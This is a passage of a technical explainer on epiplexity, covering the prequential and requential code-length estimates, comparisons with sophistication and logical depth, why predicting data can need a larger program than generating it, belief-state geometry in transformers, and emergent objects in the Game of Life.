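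The guarantee is small, on the order of 20 bits for strings of a million bits, and Finzi and colleagues call logarithmic growth very modest compared with what they see in natural data. Counting arguments of this kind also do not identify the key. More importantly for the distribution-matching view, the source's own program has to store the key, so it too is about m bits long. The best model can be longer than that by at most a constant, because the model and the data part together take at most 2m bits plus a constant, and the data part takes at least m. So the theorem proves that a bounded learner can have much to learn from some sources, but the source in the proof contains at least as much.

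A good model can exist even if training cannot find it. Fortnow describes a source that encrypts a random x with a fixed key and outputs the encrypted version followed by x. A program with the key built in can compute every probability quickly, but an efficient procedure that learned this program from samples would break the cipher. The definition of epiplexity allows such a program because it limits the time needed to run a model, not the time needed to find one.

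These results assume that one-way functions exist, which is unproved. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a different hardness assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, by finding a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm's running time for n variables is roughly 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. That still grows faster than any polynomial, so one-way functions of the kind these theorems assume could still exist.

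### Prequential coding

Nobody can search through all programs to find P*. Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. They describe the training run that produced the network's weights instead of storing the weights themselves.

*Prequential* is short for "predictive sequential". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the method to a 1984 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's probabilities, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their networks on it in the same way. The networks are still identical but slightly better, and the sender and receiver use them for the second batch,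 and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the training data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses on all the batches, which is the area under the loss curve.

That total pays for the data as well as the model. To isolate the model, one subtracts what the same data would cost if the final network encoded them from the start:

|P_preq| ≈ Σᵢ [ log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ) ],

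where Zᵢ is the i-th piece of training data, Pᵢ is the network just before training on it, and P_M is the final network. What remains is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) calls this part the excess loss and the subtracted part the asymptotic loss.

Suppose a network trains on a million tokens, and its loss starts at 5 bits per token, ends at 3 and averages 3.5 over the run. Encoding the data with the network as it trains takes 3.5 million bits, while encoding the same data with the final network would take 3 million. The difference of 500,000 bits, or about 62 kilobytes, is an estimate of how much the network learned. On random data the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. On data with a very simple pattern, the loss falls at once and then stays flat, so the estimate is small. The estimate is large only when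 the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training.

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues repeat this with networks of many sizes and choose the run with the shortest two-part code within the compute limit. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and encoding a separate set of 𝒟 tokens takes another 2N𝒟. With a million parameters, a million training tokens and a million tokens to encode, the total is about 8 trillion operations. The decoder has to repeat the training run, so the limit covers training as well as use, which makes the estimate stricter than the formal definition.

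For some kinds of data, the loss follows such a regular curve that a formula can replace the training runs. If a very large network's loss after D tokens is E + (D₀/D)^β, the area above the final loss is

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

With unlimited compute, the best run uses as many training tokens as there are tokens to encode. For language, Finzi and colleagues use β = 0.285, D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens and E = 1.69 nats. A trillion tokens have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, and a time-bounded entropy of about 2.7 trillion bits. By this estimate, about 3 per cent of the total is structure. "Unlimited compute" in this formula means an ever larger network, and training such a network may never produce a short program that a search through all programs would find.

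Prequential coding is a heuristic because it subtracts one estimated description length from another. The subtraction relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity: up to small terms, the length of the shortest description of a model equals that of the model and data together minus that of the data given the model. But training runs give only upper bounds on these two lengths, and the difference between two upper bounds need not bound the true difference in either direction. If the true lengths were 10 and 4, for example, upper bounds of 11 and 9 would give a difference of 2 instead of 6. The theorem also fails under a time limit, so there may be no program of the estimated length that rebuilds the network fast enough. In the example above, a receiver would need the full message of 3.5 million bits to reconstruct the network, not just 500,000 bits.

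### Requential coding

Requential coding avoids the subtraction by never sending the real data. It describes one network, the student, using a second network, the teacher, which normally trains on real data.

1. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student and the same seed for a pseudorandom generator. Only the sender has the teacher.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from its own distribution. The shared seed makes the list the same on both sides.
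3. The sender picks a candidate with a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and sends its number.
4. The receiver regenerates that batch, and both sides train the student on it. They then return to the second step.

The message can be shorter because the student can train on any batch that is typical of the teacher. Suppose the student's distribution is a fair coin and the teacher's is a bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Using the student to encode an exact record of a thousand tosses takes 1,000 bits. Sending some typical record of a thousand bent-coin tosses takes about 119 bits, which is the divergence between the two distributions over all the tosses, plus a small overhead. If the two distributions are identical, the first candidate is suitable and the message is only a few bits long.

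Adding up the steps gives

|P_req| ≈ Σᵢ D(teacherᵢ ‖ studentᵢ).

Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected length of each message is at most D + 2 log(1 + D) + 5.21 bits, where D is the divergence at that step. For the thousand coin tosses, this bound is about 138 bits. The overhead beyond D hardly matters with batches of about a million tokens. Actual message lengths vary, but for a network with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the variation falls below 1 per cent of the total length within the training run, with 99 per cent confidence.

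Encoding can be impractically slow because the sender may need to examine about 2^D candidates, which is more than 10³⁵ for the thousand tosses. Smaller batches make the search feasible but add overhead. A researcher who needs only the length can skip the search, sample directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training.

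The result is an upper bound on the length of the student's shortest description, because the messages and the training procedure together are a program that produces the student. The prequential estimate does not give such a bound. The total length of the two-part code is likewise an upper bound on S_T + H_T for the same time limit. But the student's code length may be smaller than the epiplexity, S_T. For example, if one student gives a code of 500,000 bits for the model and 3,000,000 for the data, the best program might use 600,000 and 2,800,000. The total would be lower, but the epiplexity would be 600,000 bits, which is more than the first student's code length.

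### How far the two estimates agree

Finzi and colleagues compared the prequential and requential estimates on cellular automata, two kinds of problem with hidden inputs, and natural data such as text and images. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, but the two usually gave a similar ranking of the data sets, especially within each group. The researchers do not guarantee that this holds for other data. They recommend prequential coding for rough rankings, since anyone with an existing loss curve can compute it, and requential coding for accurate figures.

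The gap arises because the prequential estimate behaves like requential coding with a teacher that has already finished training, so at every step it includes the whole distance between the student and the final model. When the teacher stays just ahead of the student, the student makes the same progress in small steps that each add few bits.

The January paper on epiplexity used requential coding before a full account of it had been published. Qiu and colleagues published one in July 2026, with the proof of the bound and two ways to shorten the code. The first averages the teacher's recent versions, which removes noise that would otherwise lengthen the code. The second occasionally resets the teacher to the student's weights and retrains it until it regains its earlier loss, which usually brings it closer to the student. In tests on networks with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training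 tokens, the requential code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude below the full prequential code length. Even after the subtraction, the prequential figure was well above the requential one.

Their results support the idea that the code length measures learning rather than network size. At the same loss, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones. When they trained networks on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repeating strings, images and text, both kinds of strings gave very short codes, images gave a much longer one, and text gave the longest. The full prequential code was nearly the same length for random strings, images and text, because most of its length encoded randomness.

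The method still counts some things that few people would call structure. When Qiu and colleagues trained a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing as the network memorised them, so they used a single pass to compare data sets. The code also includes information the student learned early and later forgot. It describes the student, which may differ from the teacher whose abilities a researcher wants to explain. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which uses a related quantity, states that "information absorbed" in this sense describes compression by a particular algorithm, not meanings or internal representations. A large estimate therefore does not show what the network has learned or whether what it learned is useful elsewhere.

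*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that a training algorithm could optimise directly. It proposes a substitute formula for that purpose.

### Older measures of structure

Several earlier measures also try to separate structure from randomness. They differ in what they count and in whether they limit the observer's computation.

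| Measure | What it counts | Limit on computation |
|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | Bits in the smallest model that leaves only randomness unexplained | None |
| Logical depth | Steps a nearly shortest program takes to output the string | None |
| Statistical complexity | Entropy of the states that the best predictor must keep track of | None |
| Usable (V-) information | Reduction in log loss within a chosen family of models | On using a model, not on finding it |
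| Epiplexity | Bits in the model part of the shortest time-limited two-part code | On running the model |

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the closest precursor of epiplexity. It applies to a single string and splits the string's shortest description into a model and a random remainder. Because the definition sets no limit on computation time, a pseudorandom string can be described by a short program and a seed. Finzi and colleagues add that, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, no formal system can prove that any particular string has sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

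Simply adding a time limit to sophistication fails, because the "model" can then be a general-purpose interpreter with a timer, and the "random remainder" can be a short, fast program for the string. Every string would have the same small sophistication. Epiplexity avoids this problem because its data part must be a log loss, and the model has to compute the probability behind it within the time limit. To do that, the interpreter would have to add up the probabilities of all the programs that output the string.

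Logical depth, due to Charles Bennett, measures a program's running time instead of its length in bits. A string is deep if its shortest and nearly shortest programs all take a long time to run, as with the states that some cellular automata reach after many steps. Statistical complexity, which comes from physics, groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions and takes the entropy of the groups. An endless alternation of 0s and 1s has two groups, one for each possible last symbol, so its statistical complexity is 1 bit, while fair coin tosses have one group and a complexity of zero. Statistical complexity agrees with epiplexity on coin tosses, but it allows the predictor unlimited computation, so the predictor would be able to predict the output of a pseudorandom generator.

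Usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, does restrict the observer. It measures how much the lowest expected loss that any model in a chosen family can reach falls when the models receive some extra input. The family can be all models that run within a time limit. But the lowest loss corresponds to H_T, not S_T, and the length of the model isn't counted. The lowest loss is half a bit per symbol for both files at the start of this section, and it doesn't include the table of 1,024 bits.

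## Why can predicting data take a larger program than producing it?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the example of a detective novel in 2019 to explain how much predicting the next word can require. If the novel ends by naming the murderer, a model that gives the right name a high probability has to work out the culprit from the clues. Finzi and colleagues, who quote Sutskever, add that the novelist need not have done this, since the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then written clues to fit. They call the reader's task induction, meaning inferring a source's hidden inputs from its visible outputs.

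### A source with three bits

The effect appears even in a very small source that tosses three fair coins to get the bits z₁, z₂ and z₃. It prints z₂ and z₃ but not z₁. It then prints a = z₁ XOR z₂, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and b = z₁ AND z₃, which is 1 if both are 1.

Whatever z₂ is, a is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every model loses at least one bit on it. Once a is visible, the best model can compute z₁ as a XOR z₂ and then use z₁ and z₃ to predict b with no loss. For example, if z₂ and z₃ are both 1 and a is 0, then z₁ is 1 and so is b. A model that didn't recover z₁ could still predict that b is 0 when z₃ is 0, but when z₃ is 1 it could do no better than give 0 and 1 equal probability, so it would lose half a bit on average.

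The predictor recovers z₁ from a, which the source doesn't need to do because it has z₁ from the start. This extra step lowers the loss by half a bit per example, so it is neither redundant nor a mistake. That contradicts the distribution-matching view, on which anything a trained model contains beyond the source's program must be one or the other. The step adds only one XOR, and the predictor's method would produce the data equally well, by tossing coins for z₂, z₃ and a and then computing b.

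Finzi and colleagues generalise this example. Their source draws a random string Z and outputs it with h bits at fixed positions removed, followed by f(Z), where f is a short, fast function. How much the model has to add depends on how hard f is to invert.

### Hidden inputs and the sum over them

If the hidden inputs are continuous quantities, such as positions or temperatures, the sum over them that gives an output's probability becomes an integral:

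P(x) = ∫ P(x | z) P(z) dz.

Approximating it on a grid with 100 points per quantity takes 100 evaluations for one hidden quantity and 10²⁰ for ten.

Working backwards can replace the sum. By Bayes' rule, any single z that could have produced x satisfies

P(x) = P(z) · P(x | z) / P(z | x).

In the earlier example of two dice that total 9, the throw "3, then 6" has a probability of 1/36, always gives 9, and accounts for a quarter of all 9s. Dividing 1/36 by 1/4 gives 1/9, the probability of a 9, without adding up the other throws. Unlike sampling, this method requires knowing the posterior, P(z | x), which is the probability of a hidden input z given the output x.

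None of this depends on predicting from left to right. Finzi and colleagues argue that the need for induction arises in any model trained by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it, because such a model has to evaluate examples it did not generate. Their clearest case is the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks often used for images. The decoder turns a random z into an example. The encoder receives an example and returns a distribution q(z | x) over the hidden inputs that might lie behind it. Training maximises

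E_q[log P(x | z)] − D(q(z | x) ‖ P(z)) = log P(x) − D(q(z | x) ‖ P(z | x)).

The left side is practical to estimate. As the right side shows, the left side is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly the encoder's error in approximating the posterior, so training improves the encoder along with the decoder. Someone who only wants new images can delete the encoder after training. The argument doesn't cover generative adversarial networks, which train a sampler without computing likelihoods.

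### Generators and evaluators

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) studied this difference in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*. In their setting, a learner receives samples from an unknown source and has to produce a good model of it in polynomial time. The model can be a generator, which is a circuit that turns random bits into samples, or an evaluator, which is a circuit that computes the probability of any given string. They found a family of sources for which a learner can reconstruct the generator perfectly, although small evaluators probably do not exist.

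Each output bit in this family is the OR of a few random input bits, so it is 0 only if all of them are 0. The same input can feed several outputs. An OR of r random bits is 0 with probability 2⁻ʳ, so a learner can find r by counting how often the output is 0. If two outputs are each 0 in an eighth of the samples, each has three inputs. If both are 0 together in 1/32 of the samples, they have five distinct inputs in total, so they share one. The learner repeats this with larger groups of outputs until it has recovered all the wiring. Its running time is polynomial in the number of outputs if there is a fixed limit on the number of inputs per output.

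Computing the probability that such a circuit produces a given output can be as hard as counting the variable settings that satisfy a formula. For example, five of the eight possible settings satisfy the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)". Kearns and colleagues build a circuit whose hidden inputs are the variables and one random switch for each pair of variables. For each pair, the circuit outputs the switch and the OR of the switch and the two variables. Suppose the switches for the formula's two pairs are 0, the third switch is 1, and all three ORs are 1. The switches take these values with probability 1/8. The third OR must be 1 because its switch is 1, but the other two are both 1 only if the variables satisfy the formula, which has probability 5/8. The probability of the whole output is therefore 5/64, and anyone who could compute it could multiply by 64 to recover the count.

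For long formulas, this kind of counting is #P-hard, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Unless small circuits can solve #P-hard problems, some of these OR sources have no small evaluator.

Kearns and colleagues separate feasible tasks from infeasible ones, not short programs from long ones. Their hardness theorem also concerns exact probabilities for the hardest outputs, whereas log loss is an average and tolerates small errors. If a source has no fast evaluator, likelihood training can only approximate its probabilities, and the theorem does not establish whether the best approximation is longer or shorter than the generator.

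Two years later, Naor showed in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* that the reverse can also happen. For some sources, a learner can feasibly find an evaluator but not a generator. Digital signatures are an example. Suppose a source holds a secret key and outputs its public key, a random message and the message's signature, and that each message has exactly one valid signature. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, so evaluating is easy. A correctly signed message of m bits has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and everything else has probability zero. But to generate new signed messages, the learner would have to forge signatures.

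Language models cannot take advantage of such a source. An evaluator that checks signatures scores the whole string at once, but a language model has to assign a probability to the signature's first bit before seeing the rest. A model that predicted every bit well could also sample valid signatures. The definition of epiplexity likewise requires a model that can both sample and evaluate.

In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao notes that both separations rely on reasonable but unproved assumptions. Xiao also shows that generators are not easy to learn in general, because an algorithm that could learn one for every source with a small circuit could also be used to invert circuits that cryptographers assume nobody can invert. Neither task is always easier, so they have to be compared for each source.

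### Sources with hidden states

Predicting data can take far more memory than generating it, even with unlimited time. A hidden Markov source, for example, has a few internal states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to another state, with probabilities for both that depend on its current state. Observers see only the symbols.

Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, give the example of an alarm with two hidden regimes. In the calm regime the alarm sounds with probability 1/10 at each step, and in the busy regime with probability 9/10. The regime stays the same from one step to the next with probability 4/5. To produce this stream, a program only has to remember the current regime, which takes one bit. An observer who wants to predict it has to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each regime, and update it after every step:

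| Observed so far | Belief that the next step is busy | Probability of an alarm next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Alarm | 0.740 | 0.692 |
| Alarm, alarm | 0.777 | 0.722 |
| Alarm, silence | 0.344 | 0.375 |
| Silence, alarm | 0.656 | 0.625 |

The first alarm raises the probability that the current step is busy from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the next step is busy is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The last two rows differ because a recent alarm affects this probability more than an older one does. During an unbroken run of alarms, the probability that the next step is busy rises from 0.7400 to 0.7775, 0.7815 and 0.7819, approaching 0.7820 without reaching it. Each length of run therefore gives a different probability, and the best predictor has to distinguish infinitely many of them.

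Predicting data normally takes a larger program than producing it. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain that sources with finitely many hidden states generally require uncountably many predictive states, which they trace to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. For one two-state source, the possible beliefs about its hidden state form a Cantor set, which is what remains of a line segment after one removes its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The statistical complexity of such a source is infinite, so Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast the required memory grows as one records the beliefs more finely.

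Generating data can take less memory than predicting it, even when the predictor needs only two states. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) studies sources in which each bit depends only on the one before. Suppose each bit repeats its predecessor 55 per cent of the time. A predictor needs one bit of memory to remember the last bit. A generator can toss a fair coin 90 per cent of the time and copy the last bit the other 10 per cent. If it decides in advance which to do, it has to remember the last bit only when it is about to copy it. Its memory is then in the state "toss" 90 per cent of the time, "print 0" 5 per cent and "print 1" 5 per cent, for an entropy of about 0.57 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues credit this three-state design to Wolfgang Löhr and construct generators that need even less memory.

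### Infinitely many beliefs, one short rule

Memory is not program length, however. A program that counts upwards also passes through infinitely many values. Every belief in the alarm example comes from the same rule,

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Here η is the current belief written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the source's probabilities for emitting the symbol x while moving from one state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of 1s, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new belief sum to one. The denominator is also the probability of x, which the log loss requires. The rule uses only the source's tables, and with N states it takes about N² multiplications per symbol. The predictor's program is a few lines longer than the source's, no matter how many beliefs the predictor passes through. For a source with few hidden states, infinite statistical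 complexity therefore does not imply high epiplexity.

The memory needed is also modest if small errors are acceptable. Feng and Meng prove that, when every transition between hidden states is possible, about log(1/ε) bits are enough to answer any question about the future with an error of at most ε, because each update partly erases earlier rounding errors. In their setting, generating can take more memory than predicting. If a generator's state depends only on the symbols it has already emitted, its errors add up, and producing T symbols can take on the order of log(T/ε) bits. The dependence on T disappears if the generator may keep a private random state, as the alarm's own source does, or if the permitted error is a fixed amount per symbol. Feng and Meng count only the memory carried from one symbol to the next, not the source's probabilities or the update rule, so their bounds don't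 measure program length either.

When the hidden state is large, the update rule is still one line, but it is too slow to use. A row of 32 hidden cells, for example, can be in 2³² states, so an exact belief about it is a list of more than four billion probabilities. The best program that runs in time may then be a longer one that exploits some special feature of the source.

A fast evaluator may also exist that no efficient learner can find, as with Fortnow's encrypted source. Kearns and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn evaluators for all probabilistic finite automata (sources with a finite number of hidden states) if the following puzzle is hard. Someone labels random bit strings by whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even, then flips some of the labels, and the solver has to work out the labelling rule.

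### Belief states inside transformers

Trained networks develop something like these beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences from hidden Markov sources. One source had three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points together form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity as 64 numbers at each position and fitted a linear formula to estimate the correct belief from those numbers. The estimates clearly showed the fractal, including when the researchers fitted the formula on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every estimate fell at the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method had not created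 the pattern.

A second source repeatedly emitted two random bits followed by their XOR. It has five hidden states, but an observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins passes through 36 different beliefs about the current state. Many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit and differ only in their predictions for later bits, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues conclude that trained models should learn "more than the hidden structure of the data generating process", because they also have to learn to update beliefs about it.

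The textbook rule processes symbols one after another, while a transformer's attention layers process all positions at once, so the networks do not simply carry out that rule. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. For one source, the weight of a correction shrank by 45 per cent with each step back. The layer after attention then turned the sum into something close to the correct belief. The network's architecture largely determines this method, which appears in neither the source nor the textbook rule.

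Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden sources side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens. An exact joint belief about all five takes 242 numbers. Because the sources were independent, five separate beliefs totaling 10 numbers hold the same information, and the trained networks used about 10 dimensions. The researchers then linked the sources so that separate beliefs lost some information. The networks still started with the compact representation and added dimensions only gradually.

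Longer training brings a network's beliefs closer to the ideal, up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps each and found that prediction loss and belief error both fell smoothly. But in one run of 100 million steps, the belief error eventually rose again and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot represent the exact beliefs, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may converge on a nearby approximation that it can represent.

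All these sources are artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea arranged eight unrelated features in a ring and pushed a language model's internal activity towards one of them as it wrote, moving to a neighbouring feature about every 20 tokens. A smaller network, trained only on the text, identified the active feature 58 per cent of the time, while an ideal observer who knew the first model's probabilities managed 76 per cent. A linear readout of the smaller network's beliefs reached an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the features changed in no particular order, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the features and only a little from knowing their order around the ring. These experiments show that the beliefs can be read from the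 networks' activity, but they do not prove that the networks use them to predict.

### Rule 30 with hidden cells

Finzi and colleagues measured how epiplexity changes when a model has to infer hidden inputs. Their first experiment used rule 30, a cellular automaton whose rows look random. A cell's next value is its left neighbour XOR (itself OR its right neighbour). The source generated 32 random cells and applied the rule four times. A three-layer transformer was given the starting row without its first h cells, with h between 0 and 5, and had to predict the final row from left to right. It trained on about 31 million rows, less than 1 per cent of the 4.3 billion possible starting rows, so it could not have succeeded by memorising every row.

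In each case the loss settled at h bits per row, the lowest value possible, but the compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues consider this growth consistent with a network that runs all 2ʰ possible settings of the hidden cells through the rule and discards those that conflict with the output cells seen so far. They infer this strategy from the growth in compute, not from inspecting the network's circuits. The measured epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells.

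### Markov chains with missing rows

The second experiment used an inverse that is easy to compute. A Markov chain on eight symbols is an 8 × 8 table in which each row gives the probabilities of the next symbol for one current symbol. For every sequence, the source drew a new random table and used it to generate 512 symbols. The transformer's input was the table with h rows missing, followed by the sequence.

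The model can look up the current symbol's row if it is visible, but otherwise has to estimate it from the sequence so far. Suppose the symbol C has appeared ten times and D has followed it six times. If all possible rows were equally likely in advance, the best estimate of the chance that D comes next is (6 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 39 per cent. This estimate is an integral over every row the source might have drawn, but the integral has a simple solution that requires only counting. The source doesn't need to count because it has the whole table.

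A model can rely on lookup alone when no rows are missing and on estimation alone when all eight are. When only some were missing, the networks' final loss matched the theoretical value for a model that does both. They first learned to look up rows, using the overall symbol frequencies in place of the missing ones, and later learned to estimate the missing rows. Measured epiplexity was higher when only some rows were missing than when none or all were.

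### A longer program or a longer encoding?

Finzi and colleagues correctly conclude that in both experiments, predicting the data needs a larger program than generating it. However, they measured code lengths for trained networks, and the result may differ for the shortest programs.

In the rule 30 experiment, an ordinary program could almost certainly try every hidden pattern within the time limit. Five hidden cells give 32 candidates, and running the rule four times on 32 cells takes 128 look-ups, so trying them all takes 4,096. A transformer of the size used in the experiment has about 2.4 million weights and performs close to 300 million arithmetic operations per row. Finzi and colleagues expect their estimates to hold while the time limit is far below the computation needed to try every hidden pattern, but with so few hidden cells, an ordinary program needs far less computation for that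 search than the network uses.

A program can recover the hidden cells without a search. After four steps, each cell depends on nine starting cells, and because of the XOR in the rule, flipping the leftmost of the nine always flips the result. The output cell four places to the right of the last hidden cell therefore depends on that hidden cell and eight visible ones. The program sets the hidden cell to 0 and computes this output cell. If the result differs from the actual output, the hidden cell must have been 1. Repeating the test on each hidden cell from right to left recovers the rest. Two different hidden patterns can therefore never give the same output, so the lowest possible loss is exactly h bits.

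An evaluator can use this method on a complete row and then check that the rest of the row agrees. A model that predicts from left to right can't, because it has to give probabilities for the first output cells before it sees the later cells that the method needs. Part of the difficulty in the experiment comes from this order of prediction. The definition of epiplexity doesn't require any particular order, so the shortest program is the rule plus a few lines, whether one cell is hidden or five. The steady rise with h is therefore a property of the networks' encodings.

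The Markov chain result agrees better with the length we would expect the shortest program to have. When only some rows are missing, the program needs instructions for both looking up and counting, plus at most about six bits to record which rows are missing. When none or all of the rows are missing, it needs only one set of instructions. The shortest program should therefore also be longest when only some rows are missing, though only by a few lines.

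The experiments are still evidence against part of the distribution-matching view. Likelihood training produced a method for estimating probabilities from counts. The model needs this method to reach the lowest loss, but the source does not contain it. Under that view, however, the best model could already need a few more lines of code than the source to return probabilities, and neither experiment shows that the shortest program needs much more than that.

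### The conjecture that the excess has no limit

Finzi and colleagues believe that for other sources the excess can be as large as one likes. They first define a property that would rule this out. Let G be a generator that turns k random bits into n bits of data within time T₁. The property holds if there are constants c₁ and c₂, the same for every generator, such that

S_{T₂}(G(U_k)) ≤ |G| + c₁ whenever T₂ > T₁ + c₂,

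where U_k stands for the k random bits. The best model would then never be more than a fixed number of bits longer than the generator. They write that it "seems likely" that no such constants exist, because there is probably no single fast method for inverting every generator. They do not prove this, and it remains a conjecture.

If the model has enough time to run G on every seed, the excess is at most a constant. A program that runs every seed is only a constant longer than G and matches the source exactly, so its data part equals the source's entropy. No model can have a smaller data part, so the best model cannot be longer than this program. The conjecture can therefore be true only if the time limit is too short to run every seed.

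As worded, it covers models that have barely more time than the generator. A stronger version that allowed the model any polynomial amount of extra time would be much harder to prove. If counting problems like the one behind the OR circuits could be solved in polynomial time, one short program could compute the output probabilities of every fast generator by counting the seeds that lead to each output. Proving the stronger version would therefore also prove that these problems have no polynomial-time solution, which is a major open problem.

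Predicting data takes a much larger program than producing it only when a model can invert the source within the time limit, but needs a long program to do so. If the source is too hard to invert, its output looks like noise to the model. If it is too easy, like the three-bit source, inverting it adds only a line or two to the program. Assuming that one-way functions exist does not settle whether sources with a large excess exist, because the output of the pseudorandom generators built from these functions has almost no epiplexity.

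Factoring shows how a time limit can favour a longer program. Suppose each example in a data set gives the product of two 50-digit primes and then the primes themselves. A few lines of code can find the factors by trial division, but that could take up to about 10⁵⁰ divisions. Sieving methods from number theory take hours or less on an ordinary computer, but their programs run to thousands of lines. Factoring each product saves the model more than 150 bits, so with enough examples and a time limit of a few hours for each, the long program gives the shorter two-part code. The generator only has to pick primes and multiply them, so its program is much shorter than the model's. But the same factoring program works for every such data set, so the difference in length is fixed. Proving the conjecture would require an endless supply of sources whose fast inverses need ever longer programs.

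## What does a model learn when it cannot afford to run the source's rule?

A model can need a longer program than its source even when it is given all of the source's inputs. Suppose it must predict a cellular automaton's row many steps after the starting row it is given. The source computes that later row by applying its rule repeatedly. A model without time for that many steps must predict the row another way. Emergence here means regularities that appear when a simple rule is applied many times and that help predict the result without running the rule. Finzi and colleagues consider emergence one of the most striking counterexamples to the distribution-matching view.

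### Objects in the Game of Life

Their main illustration is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that John Conway invented around 1970. It runs on a square grid of cells that are on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A table for this rule needs only 18 entries, one for each combination of the cell's own state and a count from zero to eight.

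A random starting board usually settles into scattered small objects. A block, which is four "on" cells in a square, never changes. Three "on" cells in a line switch between horizontal and vertical at every step, which makes them an oscillator. A glider has five "on" cells and returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further down and one further to the right:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
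. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

Someone who knows this can predict where a lone glider will be in 400 steps by moving it 100 cells down and 100 to the right. Running the rule for 400 steps on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes 400 million cell updates.

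A program could predict a whole board by finding the objects on the starting board, looking up their speeds in a catalogue, working out which will meet, and looking up what each collision leaves behind. The catalogue makes this program much longer than the rule. Twenty kinds of object can meet in 210 pairs, and the result of a collision also depends on its angle and timing. The program makes mistakes whenever the board contains an object or collision missing from the catalogue, so adding entries lowers its loss.

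The catalogue would be useless with unlimited time, because applying the rule repeatedly predicts every cell correctly. It belongs in the best model only if the time limit rules out simulation and the catalogue saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to describe.

### Real patterns, particles and coarse-graining

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point using the Game of Life in *Real Patterns* (1991). He describes how an observer can predict large arrangements "sketchily and riskily" from the behaviour of gliders and other objects, without computing the cells. The predictions are risky because stray debris can break an object. Dennett also imagines two people betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer, and both get rich. In a two-part code, Brown would have a longer model than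 Jones and a shorter data part.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the cells. Gliders add little by that test, since the starting board and the rule already describe everything that follows. But gliders do save computation, which Dennett discusses as giving up some accuracy to make prediction tractable. His most extreme example is a chess-playing computer built from gliders and other objects on a board of about 10¹³ cells. An observer who recognised the chess program could predict the board's future by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. But that regularity would not emerge from the rule on a random board, because it comes from a starting arrangement that somebody would have to design.

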